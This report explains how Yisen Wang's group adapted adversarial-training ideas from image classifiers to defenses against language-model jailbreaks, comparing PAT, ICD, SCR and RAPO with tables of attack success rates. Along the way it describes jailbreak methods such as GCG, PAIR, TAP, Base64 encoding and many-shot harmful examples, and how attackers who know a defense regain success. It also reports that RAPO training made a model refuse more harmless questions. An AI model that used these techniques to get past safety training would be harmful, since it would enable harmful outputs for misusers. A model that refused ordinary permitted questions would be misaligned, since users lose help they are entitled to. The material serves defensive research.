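# How Yisen Wang's group carried image-classifier robustness into language model safety

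## Wang's work on image classifiers and the move to language models

Adversarial robustness research studies how machine learning models behave when someone deliberately alters their input to make them fail. Through the 2010s most of this research concerned image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "ship" or "frog". Since 2023 many of the same researchers have worked on large language models, where the comparable attack is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to help with something it should refuse. Yisen Wang of Peking University has published on both and, with co-authors, has tried to apply methods from image classifier research to language models.

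Wang is an assistant professor and doctoral supervisor. His Peking University staff page, *Yisen Wang*, lists his field as machine learning theory and algorithms, with an emphasis on self-supervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), trustworthy machine learning and graph learning. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in 2018. An older Peking University faculty page, *Yisen Wang* (2020), also lists adversarial learning, and three of its seven representative papers are about training image classifiers to withstand attack.

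### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed by a small amount to make a model get it wrong. An attacker can make one using gradients, which are also used to train the network. Training computes the gradient of a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and adjusts the network's weights to lower that loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) does this in one step. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever the image is too far from the original, moves it back to the permitted distance.

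Researchers write that distance as ε, and a common setting is ε = 8/255. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower every one of these numbers by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. People barely notice such changes, but networks without special training fail on the altered images. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinary 8-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 89.39% of test images correctly before a 10-step PGD attack and 0% after it.

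Adversarial training is the main remedy. It trains the model on the worst perturbed inputs an attack can find, and renews them at each step. As a formula:

min over w of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_w(xᵢ′), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ its correct label, xᵢ′ the altered image and f_w the network with weights w. The bars stand for the largest change to any single colour value. The inner part searches the permitted changes to each image for the one that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. Once the weights change, the old adversarial images no longer give the highest loss, so the search has to be repeated. This is a min-max problem because the defender minimizes the same loss that the attacker maximizes. Training this way reduces accuracy on unaltered images. With standard adversarial training,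 the 8-layer network classified 66.31% of unaltered images correctly, and 40.02% under a 20-step PGD attack.

### The 2019 and 2020 papers

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network. PGD only approximates the worst image, and the quality of the training depends on the quality of that approximation. The loss turned out to be a poor gauge of it: Wang and colleagues found that training runs which ended with different levels of robustness had almost the same distribution of losses. They proposed another measure, the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). If g is the gradient of the loss at the altered image x′, then

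FOSC(x′) = max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε of ⟨z − x′, g⟩ = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

This uses the slope at x′ to estimate how much more the attacker could increase the loss by moving to another permitted image z. A value of zero means that, by this estimate, no permitted move would increase the loss. The expression on the right can be computed without a search, so a trainer can check every image during the attack.

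Using this gauge, the authors found that strong attacks help late in training but can do harm early on. When they replaced PGD with the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data, the final model became more robust. Their "dynamic" method therefore strengthens the attacks gradually. It sets a target for FOSC that falls steadily to zero, and stops the attack on each image as soon as the image meets the target. On WideResNet, a larger network, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 45.8% with standard adversarial training to 48.70%. Under the strongest attack in the comparison, the gain was less than half a point (46.8% to 47.27%), and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.3% to 85.03%. The improvement was modest, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

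The paper also proves that the method converges, up to an error that depends on how well the attack solves the inner problem. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave within the permitted region around each image, meaning that it curves down from a single peak there. But the paper describes the inner problem as typically nonconcave, so the theorem is better read as support for the idea than as a guarantee about real networks.

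The following year, *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, addressed the outer minimization. An adversarial example is defined as one that makes a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, but this leaves out the unaltered images that the network already misclassifies during training. For these images, the choice of loss had a large effect on the final robustness, while the choice of attack had little. Their method, Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART), therefore treats correctly classified and misclassified images differently in the outer minimization, and a variant also learns from unlabelled images. A third paper from this period describes Adversarial Weight Perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs.

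By 2021 progress of this kind had slowed. That June Wang moderated an online session on robust machine learning for VALSE, a Chinese seminar series on vision and learning, but did not give a talk. The announcement, VALSE's *20210616-16 总第242期 鲁棒机器学习方法与进展* (2021), put robustness on CIFAR-10 at about 60% and the gain from new work at about 1%. The panel was to discuss whether adversarial training had hit a bottleneck and whether adversarial examples threatened anyone in practice. The group's reasoning about language models comes from papers with several authors, so the views in them belong to the authors jointly.

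### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to produce content it should refuse. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the word to the bypassing of software restrictions on mobile phones. People wrote early jailbreaks by hand. They wrapped a request in role-play, translated it into a rare language or encoded it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Later attacks were automatic. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when it is added to a harmful request. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to write the prompts, and can succeed within twenty queries.

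The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A lower rate is better for the defender, while the image papers report accuracy under attack, for which higher is better. The rate depends on both the model and the attack. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, Mo and colleagues measured 92% for GCG and 55% for TAP with no defense. On Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size, GCG reached 36% and PAIR 60%. An attack that shows the model a few examples of compliance succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and never on Llama 2.

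Any such number also depends on a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to change. A white-box attacker sees the whole system, including the weights and the defense. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between, with part of the system hidden from them.

The 2019 image experiments show how much this matters. The 8-layer network with dynamic training classified 72.17% of unaltered images correctly, but only 42.40% under a white-box 20-step PGD attack. Under what that paper calls a "black-box" attack, where the attacker had to prepare the images on a different network, accuracy was almost unchanged at 72.02%.

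The 2024 paper on Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), a defense that trains a short prefix for the user's prompt, uses terms such as "grey-box" in two ways. In the threat model, they describe what the attacker knows. Grey-box means that key elements of the defense are hidden from the attacker, and Mo and colleagues call robustness to white-box attacks "an ideal goal rather than a practical one". In the experiments, the terms describe the defender's access to the protected model. "Grey-box" means that the defender can tune the prefix on that model, and "black-box" means that the defender tunes it on other models and transfers it. A good black-box result for PAT therefore shows that the prefix transfers between models, but does not show that the defense held against an attacker who knew more or less about it.

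### What changes when the input is text

Colour values in an image vary almost continuously, so an attack can change one from 100 to 101. A language model instead reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a small step along the gradient lands between them. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to rank possible replacements at each position. It then tries a random selection of them on the model and keeps the best.

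Text is harder to search than images even when there are far fewer possibilities, because changing one token may change the loss substantially, while neighbouring pictures have nearly the same loss. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and with ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings, which makes roughly 10^3,780 permitted pictures. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the size Llama 2 uses, make about 10^90 strings.

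Text also lacks a counterpart to ε. For images, ε limits the changes an attacker may make, which gives "the worst permitted input" a definite meaning. It also keeps the right answer fixed, since a frog whose colour values have each moved by 8 levels or fewer is still a frog. The simulated attacker in PAT may fill its twenty positions with any tokens, and people who write jailbreaks ignore even that length limit and may rewrite the entire request. A defender of a language model therefore has to choose a family of attacks to train against, and success against that family is, by itself, weak evidence of robustness to prompts outside it.

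Failure is also harder to measure in a language model than in a classifier. A classifier fails when its label differs from the correct one, which a program can check with a single comparison. Whether an answer is harmful depends on what it means, so a person or another model has to judge it. Attacks such as GCG optimize a proxy for harm, the probability that the model begins its reply with words like "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". A model may begin that way and write nothing usable, or it may give dangerous detail with no such opening. What the attacker optimizes can therefore differ from what the evaluator counts much more than it does for images, where both refer to the same label. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0%, so Mo and colleagues also report general ability on two standard benchmarks. Accuracy on unaltered images serves the same purpose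 in the older work.

### Who wrote what

Two of Wang's co-authors have published on both subjects. Mo is a fourth-year doctoral candidate at Peking University, advised by Wang, and expects to graduate in June 2027, according to *Welcome to Yichuan Mo’s Homepage!*. Mo's *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) applied adversarial training to image models that use the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and it cites both MART and AWP. PAT followed in 2024, with Mo and Yuji Wang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University as joint first authors, Zeming Wei as third author and Yisen Wang as corresponding author. Mo also published two papers that year on diffusion models, which generate images, so the move from classifiers to language models was not direct. One paper defends diffusion models against backdoors, and the other protects people's data from being exploited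 by them.

Wei began with a problem in adversarial training, which tends to leave some image classes much less robust than others. CFA, a 2023 method by Wei, Yifei Wang, Yiwen Guo and Yisen Wang, addresses this during training. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes how CFA measures robust accuracy for each class on held-out images and keeps adjusting each class's permitted perturbation size and regularization strength. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (October 2023), by Wei, Yifei Wang, Ang Li, Mo and Yisen Wang, introduced In-Context Defense (ICD), which places a few examples of refusal before the user's request.

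A homepage from mid-2025 lists Wei as an undergraduate in mathematics at Peking University, due to finish that June, and includes Wang among "Advisors & Senior Co-authors". Among Wei's later papers on language models, one 2025 preprint on defending against jailbreaks has Yisen Wang as last author. Others, including the one on Safety-Aware Probing (SAP), a method for keeping a model safe during fine-tuning, have Meng Sun as last author and do not include Wang. Author lists don't show who brought which idea to whom. There is better evidence for where PAT came from, since Mo and colleagues write that the adversarial training framework inspired it.

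The group continued its work on image classifiers at the same time. In 2025, at the leading machine learning conference ICML, Wei, Guo and Wang published a study of the features that models learn through adversarial training. Mo lists a 2026 journal paper that extends research Wang co-wrote in 2020 on how adversarial images transfer between networks. Other groups still draw on the earlier papers. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), for example, cites MART, CFA and Mo's vision-transformer study.

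## Adversarial training turned into defensive prompts

The group decided against applying adversarial training directly, which would have meant updating a language model's weights by training it on jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, first posted in October 2023, Wei, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang (the corresponding author) call adversarial training of language models "somewhat impractical and ineffective" because of the huge number of parameters and amount of data. They cite *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), a University of Maryland study by Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues that tried standard defenses from image research on language models.

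The study by Jain and colleagues gives good support for the claim that adversarial training is impractical for language models. Adversarial training needs new attacks at every step. For images, one to five gradient computations can produce an attack, while for language models, GCG needs thousands of model evaluations and can take hours to find a single string. Jain and colleagues estimate that the language model attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation.

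The evidence for calling adversarial training "ineffective" is weaker. Because optimized attacks took too much computation to generate, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on human-written harmful prompts, with a refusal as the target answer. They used these prompts for a fifth of the training. Optimized attacks still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time, compared with 96% without the extra prompts. But the model never saw an optimized attack during training, so the experiment did not test adversarial training as it is used for image classifiers.

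The group's two early defenses, PAT and ICD, add text to the prompt without changing the model's weights. PAT computes this text by an optimization modelled on adversarial training. For ICD, people write the text or collect it from a model's own refusals.

### How Prompt Adversarial Tuning works

PAT starts with 25 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test collection. Each request has two target replies, one that begins to comply and one that refuses. There are also 100 ordinary questions with good answers, taken from a set of real search queries. The algorithm then alternates between two strings of tokens:

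1. It holds the defense prefix fixed and changes a 20-token attack string, which follows each harmful request, to make the compliant reply more likely.
2. It holds the attack string fixed and changes the 15-token prefix, which comes before the request, to make the refusal more likely. The same update also rewards good answers to ordinary questions.

The 100 rounds use one attack string and one prefix for all the requests. The developer then discards the attack string and places the prefix before every user's prompt.

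Both updates use GCG's search, with 256 candidate tokens for each position and 512 trial strings per update. With 25 harmful requests and 25 ordinary questions per round, that comes to about 3.8 million prompt evaluations. The developer runs this search once, and afterwards each prompt is only 15 tokens longer.

If d is the prefix, a the attack string, q a harmful request and b an ordinary question, the two updates are:

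a: minimize −log p(compliance | d, q, a)

d: minimize α · [−log p(good answer | d, b)] + (1 − α) · [−log p(refusal | d, q, a)]

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary usefulness counts against refusal.

Mo and colleagues call this a "min-min optimization", although they write "min-max" in a later passage. "Min-min" is more accurate. In the image formula, the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower, so they cannot both gain. In PAT, each side lowers a separate loss based on its own target reply, so both can gain at once. Suppose that one round raises the probability of the refusal from 10% to 30% and that of the compliant reply from 40% to 50%, while all other replies together become less likely. The defender's loss falls from 2.30 to 1.20, and the attacker's from 0.92 to 0.69.

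In adversarial training for images, exactly solving the inner problem would give an upper bound on the loss that any permitted change to a training image could cause. PAT has no such bound even in principle, because it computes the defender's loss on an attack string chosen to elicit one particular compliant reply, and another string might raise that loss further. PAT therefore keeps the practice of training against an attacker that keeps adapting, but not the worst-case objective.

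### What the prefix achieved

Mo and colleagues tested PAT against five attacks: GCG, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN (a gradient attack that aims for readable text) and the in-context attack, which shows the model examples of compliance. They tuned a prefix directly on each of Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do not have public weights, so the researchers tuned one prefix on two sizes of Vicuna together and transferred it to the GPT models. All four models are now several generations old. MT-bench scores conversation out of 10, and MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects.

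| Model | Average attack success, without and with PAT | MT-bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 70.8% → 1.8% | 6.55 → 6.68 | 51.2 → 50.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.6% → 0.8% | 6.75 → 6.78 | 50.5 → 50.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.2% → 2.6% | 8.39 → 8.06 | 64.6 → 60.8 |
| GPT-4 | 15.2% → 0.8% | 9.32 → 8.77 | 78.8 → 77.3 |

The prefix also worked against attacks unlike the one used to train it. When Mo and colleagues encoded harmful requests in Base64, GPT-3.5 complied 32% of the time without a defense, 27% with ICD and 2% with PAT. They suspect the optimized prefix works across languages and encodings partly because it is gibberish.

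It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the simulated attacker. On Llama 2, almost any defensive text was enough. A plain reminder to put safety first, with no optimization, brought the average down to 1.4%. The methods differed more on Vicuna, where the reminder had no effect, ICD reached 16.8%, and SafeDecoding, which changes how the model selects its next token, reached 4.2%. So PAT did best on the model whose own training was weakest. But the paper's ablation study varies only the prefix length and α. It does not compare PAT with a prefix tuned without an attacker, which would show what the adversarial part contributed.

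The scoring also favours PAT somewhat. For GCG, AutoDAN and the in-context attack, an attack counted as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". PAT tunes its prefix to produce such phrases, so this score partly measures the training target. For PAIR and TAP, GPT-4 instead scored each reply from 1 to 10. PAT held these attacks to success rates of 1% and 2% on Vicuna, so phrase matching cannot explain the whole result, though only a score of 10 counted as a success. All these attacks were also prepared without knowledge of the prefix, and attackers who know the defence do considerably better, as the next section describes.

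In the ablation study, a smaller α lowered both attack success and MMLU scores. A longer prefix also strengthened the defense, but an excessively long one could reduce usefulness. Mo and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in adversarial training, although PAT's losses were much smaller. Its largest drop on MMLU was 3.8 points, whereas standard adversarial training reduced the accuracy of the 8-layer image network of 2019 on unaltered images by about 23 percentage points. The prefix leaves the model's weights unchanged, and most of the model's knowledge remains available.

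### In-Context Defense

ICD is older and simpler. The developer collects a few harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and places the pairs before the user's prompt as if they were earlier turns of the conversation. One or two pairs were enough in the first experiments. ICD and the in-context attack from the same paper both rely on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

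In the 2023 version's "black-box" test, the attacker optimized a GCG suffix on the target model itself, but without the refusal examples in the prompt. In this report's terms the test is grey-box, since only the defense was hidden. On Vicuna-7B the attack succeeded 91% of the time with no defense, 20% with one refusal example and 6% with two. On Llama-2-7B the rates were 32%, 1% and 0%.

ICD was less effective against PAIR than against GCG. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested it on three open models in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*. On average, it cut the success rate of transferred GCG suffixes from 34.9% to 9.9%, but that of PAIR only from 33.3% to 21.5%. One likely reason is that a GCG suffix works only as an exact string of tokens, so added text may disrupt it, while PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences and less fragile.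 If so, part of ICD's success against GCG comes from breaking the suffix rather than from making the model more likely to refuse.

ICD can also make a model less useful. When Mo and colleagues tested it, Vicuna-7B's MT-bench score hardly changed (6.55 to 6.43), but GPT-4's fell from 9.32 to 6.67, compared with 8.77 under PAT.

### The theorem behind ICD

The 2023 paper explained only informally that examples in a prompt act like a small amount of fine-tuning. A May 2024 revision of *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* added a theorem about how many examples are enough. The theorem treats the model as a mixture of two distributions over text, a harmful one with weight λ and a safe one with weight 1 − λ. Each example is then evidence about which distribution is producing the text.

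Δ measures how strong that evidence is. With Δ = 1, an example is typically about 2.7 times (e times) as likely under the distribution it came from as under the other. ε is the permitted gap between the model's final risk of giving a harmful answer and the risk under the desired distribution alone. The number k of examples that suffices is:

safe examples: k ≥ (1/Δ) · [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)]

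harmful examples: k ≥ (1/Δ) · [ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)]

Suppose a model has λ = 0.01, so that it is 99% safe to begin with, and let Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05. The defender's sum is 0.69 + 0.01 + 3.00 = 3.70, so 4 safe examples suffice. The attacker's sum is 0.69 + 4.61 + 3.00 = 8.30, so 9 harmful examples suffice. The difference comes entirely from λ, because only the attacker has to overcome the model's initial leaning towards safety. For either side, making the gap ten times smaller takes only two or three more examples.

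Δ matters more, and the 2023 experiments give a rough estimate of it. With one to five harmful examples, the in-context attack on Vicuna succeeded 10%, 12%, 18%, 31% and 44% of the time. If these rates are a proxy for the weight of the harmful distribution, each example multiplied the odds by about 1.6, which gives a Δ of about 0.5. At that value, both bounds would double.

The proof also assumes that earlier examples can change the balance between the harmful and safe distributions, but not either distribution's responses to a given request. This is a strong assumption, because in-context learning ordinarily means that examples change the answer itself. It also implies that a refusal's effect depends on how clearly it points to the safe distribution, not on whether it resembles the attack.

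Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is evidence against this. ICD with a fixed set of refusals that did not cover the attack lowered the attack's average success rate across three models only from 53.4% to 40.6%. Using refusals of a different jailbreak lowered it to 42.5%, but four refusals of the same kind of attack brought it below 10%. The theorem could still hold if matched examples have a larger Δ, but Δ would then depend on the attack, and nobody could calculate how many examples were needed for an attack that had not yet appeared.

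ICD draws mainly on the research methods of image robustness. The 2023 paper studies an attack and a defense as a pair, compares the attack with PGD and GCG, and tests the defense against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The defense itself uses no training, inner search for a worst case, or gradients. The paper also warns against "over-optimism about AI safety", since ICD might fail against longer suffixes or more optimization steps.

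### Retrieving examples to match the attack

Safety Context Retrieval (SCR) builds on the finding about matched examples. Taiye Chen and Wei are joint first authors, and Yisen Wang is corresponding author. SCR replaces a fixed set of refusals with a store of 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, finds the few stored requests closest to the user's prompt. The system places these requests and their refusals before the prompt. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer adds examples of it to the store without changing the language model.

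The store needs few additions. For two of the three new attacks in the study, the search found the right examples nearly every time once it held 8 to 16 of them. In the main tests Chen and colleagues added 100 examples of each new attack. They averaged the results over three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Attack | No defense | ICD | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG suffix | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
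| PAIR | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP | 29.8% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

The last three rows are the "new" attacks, for which the store held matching examples. Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM are published jailbreak methods. SCR did better than ICD throughout, but PAIR was again among the hardest attacks to stop, and one in five Skeleton Key attempts still succeeded.

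With four examples per prompt, Chen and colleagues measured a rise in memory use from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, mostly for the embedding model, and in the time for a benchmark run from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. These increases contradict their description of the added computation as negligible. Scores for general ability changed little on average.

SCR also departs from the aim of adversarial training, which was meant to protect a model in advance against every attack within the permitted distance. Chen and colleagues consider safety against every possible jailbreak unachievable, so instead of looking for a worst case beforehand, they respond quickly once someone has identified an attack. The model's users are exposed until that response is in place.

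### From examples to reasoning models

*IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading journal, published the ICD paper in 2026, with Yisen Wang as the last of five authors. In the abstract, Wei and colleagues (2026) present ICD as suited to "robust safeguards for real-world deployment", a more confident claim than the 2023 warning.

Wei has also applied the idea to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yisen Wang is not an author of this work. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the chain of thought as context that the model supplies for itself, so a sentence there that identifies a request as harmful works much like a refusal example in ICD. They prove, for a simplified model, that refusing a harmful goal wrapped in k harmless concepts requires a number of these safety judgments that grows at least in proportion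 to k.

Measurements on a small reasoning model, Qwen-3-1.7B, are consistent with this explanation. Attack success rose from 9% at the simplest of three levels of jailbreak to 58% at the most complex. At every level, safety reasoning took up a larger share of the chain of thought when the model refused than when it complied. The shares were 55.1% and 27.2% at the simplest level, and 24.8% and 6.4% at the most complex. These are correlations, and the model may write more about safety because it is already going to refuse.

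The method, Risk-Aware Preference Optimization (RAPO), trains the model's weights, which the 2023 paper advised against. The model first learns from worked examples to begin its reasoning with a safety analysis. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judge model rewards analyses whose depth suits the complexity of the prompt, and separately rewards final replies that refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. RAPO is not adversarial training either, because its jailbreaks come from fixed collections and no attacker generates new ones as the model improves.

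On the WildJailbreak benchmark, attack success fell from 68.7% to 5.6% for a small DeepSeek model and from 62.3% to 7.4% for Qwen-3-8B. These figures probably overstate the method's effect, because the jailbreaks used in the reinforcement learning came from the same research project as the benchmark. On SorryBench, a separate benchmark, attack success fell from 31.2% to 5.7% and from 16.6% to 2.7%. Training also made Qwen-3-8B refuse more harmless questions that sounded suspicious, and the share it answered fell from 99.2% to 90.4%. PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompts in response to the model's replies, still succeeded 15% of the time on the DeepSeek model and 17% on Qwen-3-1.7B.

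## Whether worst-case robustness carried over

Researchers who work on image classifiers judge a defense by how well it withstands an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. Every attacker works within the same ε, so that all defenses face the same problem. Many papers also report accuracy under AutoAttack, a common test that runs four attacks with the same settings for every defense. Three use gradients and one only queries the network. An image counts toward accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. AutoAttack is a minimum check, because its attacks do not change to suit an unusual defense.

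*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Huanran Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind this standard and applies it to language models. A model is robust in the worst case if no input in the permitted region makes it fail. An attack can disprove this but cannot prove it, because a better attack might succeed where it failed. Robustness measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case robustness. If the attacker sees the whole system, it is also a cautious estimate of robustness to weaker attackers, who should do no better. This makes white-box tests useful even when few real attackers have such access.

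### PAT's case for a weaker standard

Mo and colleagues argue that language models need a different standard of robustness because a developer who runs a model can monitor its inputs and outputs and add a prefix to every prompt. They call white-box robustness "often too demanding" for such systems and argue that research should instead aim for grey-box robustness, where the attacker cannot see the model's weights or any detection models.

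Developers do have this control when they run a chatbot on their own servers. But a prefix is harder to hide than weights, because the model reads it as text and can repeat it. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, trained a similar defensive string and found that models sometimes mentioned it in their replies, mainly when the user's instruction was short. PAT puts the same prefix before every prompt, so one leak would expose it for all users until the developer trained a new one. Monitoring might catch some attacks, but PAT's experiments do not include it.

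A secret prefix may also give little protection against attacks that use the model's replies to refine their prompts. PAIR, which does this without using the model's weights, succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna-7B when PAT was hidden and 21% when the attacker knew about it. Mo and colleagues do not explain what changed for PAIR between the two tests. If the attacker read the prefix in the second test, secrecy helped. But if the only change was that PAIR could refine its prompts against the protected model, any user of a public chatbot could do the same without seeing the prefix.

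The argument does not fit open-weight models. Anyone who downloads Vicuna or Llama 2 can run it without the prefix. PAT can still protect an online service built on such a model, but attackers have the weights, which the argument assumes are hidden. The experiments did not rely on that assumption, since GCG used the weights of both models.

There is good evidence that white-box robustness is hard to achieve. In 2021, after years of work, the best image classifiers still misclassified about a third of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Huanran Chen and colleagues found that stronger white-box attacks left most of the non-random defenses they tested, including PAT and ICD, with almost no robustness. They add that such defenses may still be useful in practice. This difficulty is a good reason not to require a high white-box score before deployment. Researchers should still measure white-box robustness,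 because tests in which the attacker cannot see the defense do not show how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

### Results when the attacker knows the defense

Mo and colleagues did run such a test. They assumed that both the model's weights and the defense had leaked, and repeated four of their five attacks:

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, no defense | PAT hidden | PAT known | Llama-2-7B, no defense | PAT hidden | PAT known |
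|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |
| Average | 74.5% | 2.3% | 24.8% | 40.8% | 1.0% | 12.3% |

Attacks on either model succeeded more than ten times as often when the attacker knew the defense. PAT still stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, so it does not rely on secrecy alone. These rates are lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve. The listed settings give PAIR and TAP five iterations each, and the paper does not mention a larger budget for the adaptive test. Mo and colleagues describe the result as "reliable robustness", but acknowledge in an appendix that PAT could be less effective against attackers who know the defense.

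ICD lost more of its protection. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* tested it against a white-box attacker, who optimized the attack with the refusal examples in the prompt. With two examples, GCG's average success rate over Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen fell from 65% to 40%, and AutoDAN's from 67% to 44%. The effect varied widely between models, with GCG's success rate falling from 95% to 75% on Vicuna and from 63% to 24% on Qwen. In the 2023 experiment, where the examples were hidden from the attacker, two examples had reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna to 6%.

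An attacker who doesn't know ICD is in use can still overcome it by adding more harmful examples to the prompt. In the same paper's tests on Vicuna, the harmful examples came after two safe ones from the developer. One harmful example succeeded 1% of the time, five succeeded 36% of the time and ten succeeded 56% of the time. Without ICD, the rates were 8%, 45% and 87%. The authors suggest placing the safe examples after the user's text instead, but don't report testing this.

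### A guarantee for changes to a few tokens

For images, some methods can prove that no permitted change will alter the network's answer. Huanran Chen and colleagues adapted one of them, randomized smoothing, to detectors of harmful prompts. They measure distance as the number of tokens that differ from the original prompt, which gives text a rough counterpart to ε.

In one version, software masks each token with probability β before the detector reads the prompt, and averages the detector's score over many random maskings. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the masks cover all of them, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. Therefore:

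score after the attack ≥ score before the attack − (1 − β^d)

If β is 0.9, the detection threshold is 0.5 and a harmful prompt scores 0.99, then its score after six replacements is at least 0.99 − 0.47 = 0.52, so the detector still flags it. After seven, the lower bound is 0.47 and detection is no longer guaranteed. The drawback is that the detector has to classify the prompt from about a tenth of its text.

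Using random replacement instead of masks, the authors certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens in AdvBench prompts. When the attacker could change only a suffix, they certified a Llama-3-8B detector against an average of 6.41 tokens. Both guarantees cover fewer tokens than the 20 available to PAT's simulated attacker. They also cover only the detector's decision, and the authors expect that certifying a language model's own answers will remain difficult. Limiting the number of changed tokens also does not preserve a prompt's meaning the way limiting ε preserves an image's. The authors note that a 20-token suffix can be enough to turn a harmful request into a safe one.

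### Robust Prompt Optimization

Zhou and colleagues developed their defense, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), at about the same time as PAT. It trains a 20-token suffix on Llama-2-7B against GCG, PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks. Every 50 steps, the algorithm picks the jailbreak most likely to make the model comply with each request despite the current suffix. It then adjusts the suffix to make refusal more likely. Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective, but as in PAT, the attacker and defender optimize different losses. Their analysis suggests that the protection may weaken if a later attack is stronger than those used in training.

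On JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful requests, RPO cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 16% on Vicuna and from 50% to 6% on GPT-4. When the attacker knew the suffix, PAIR's rate on Vicuna rose only to 20%, and GCG's from 0% to 1%. Both attacks stayed at 0% on Llama 2, but this is weak evidence because PAIR had succeeded only 4% of the time and GCG 2% without any defense.

RPO did much worse on HarmBench, a larger collection with more varied requests. Average attack success on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. Four of the six attacks were new to RPO, but PAIR was not, and its success rate fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that text jailbreaks may be easier to address than attacks on images. Their HarmBench results and the later white-box work are evidence against this.

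### Why the published numbers are hard to compare

PAIR's measured success rate on Llama-2-7B with no defense varied widely with the test setup. Mo and colleagues measured 60%, the ICD paper 26%, and Zhou and colleagues 4%. Mo and colleagues gave PAIR five iterations and counted only answers that GPT-4 scored 10 out of 10. The ICD paper used 20 steps and combined a list of refusal phrases with a judge model, with people settling disagreements. Zhou and colleagues used other requests and a safety classifier, Llama Guard. PAIR's results also vary between runs. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark study, tested 13 attacks repeatedly on the same questions, and only one gave less consistent results than PAIR.

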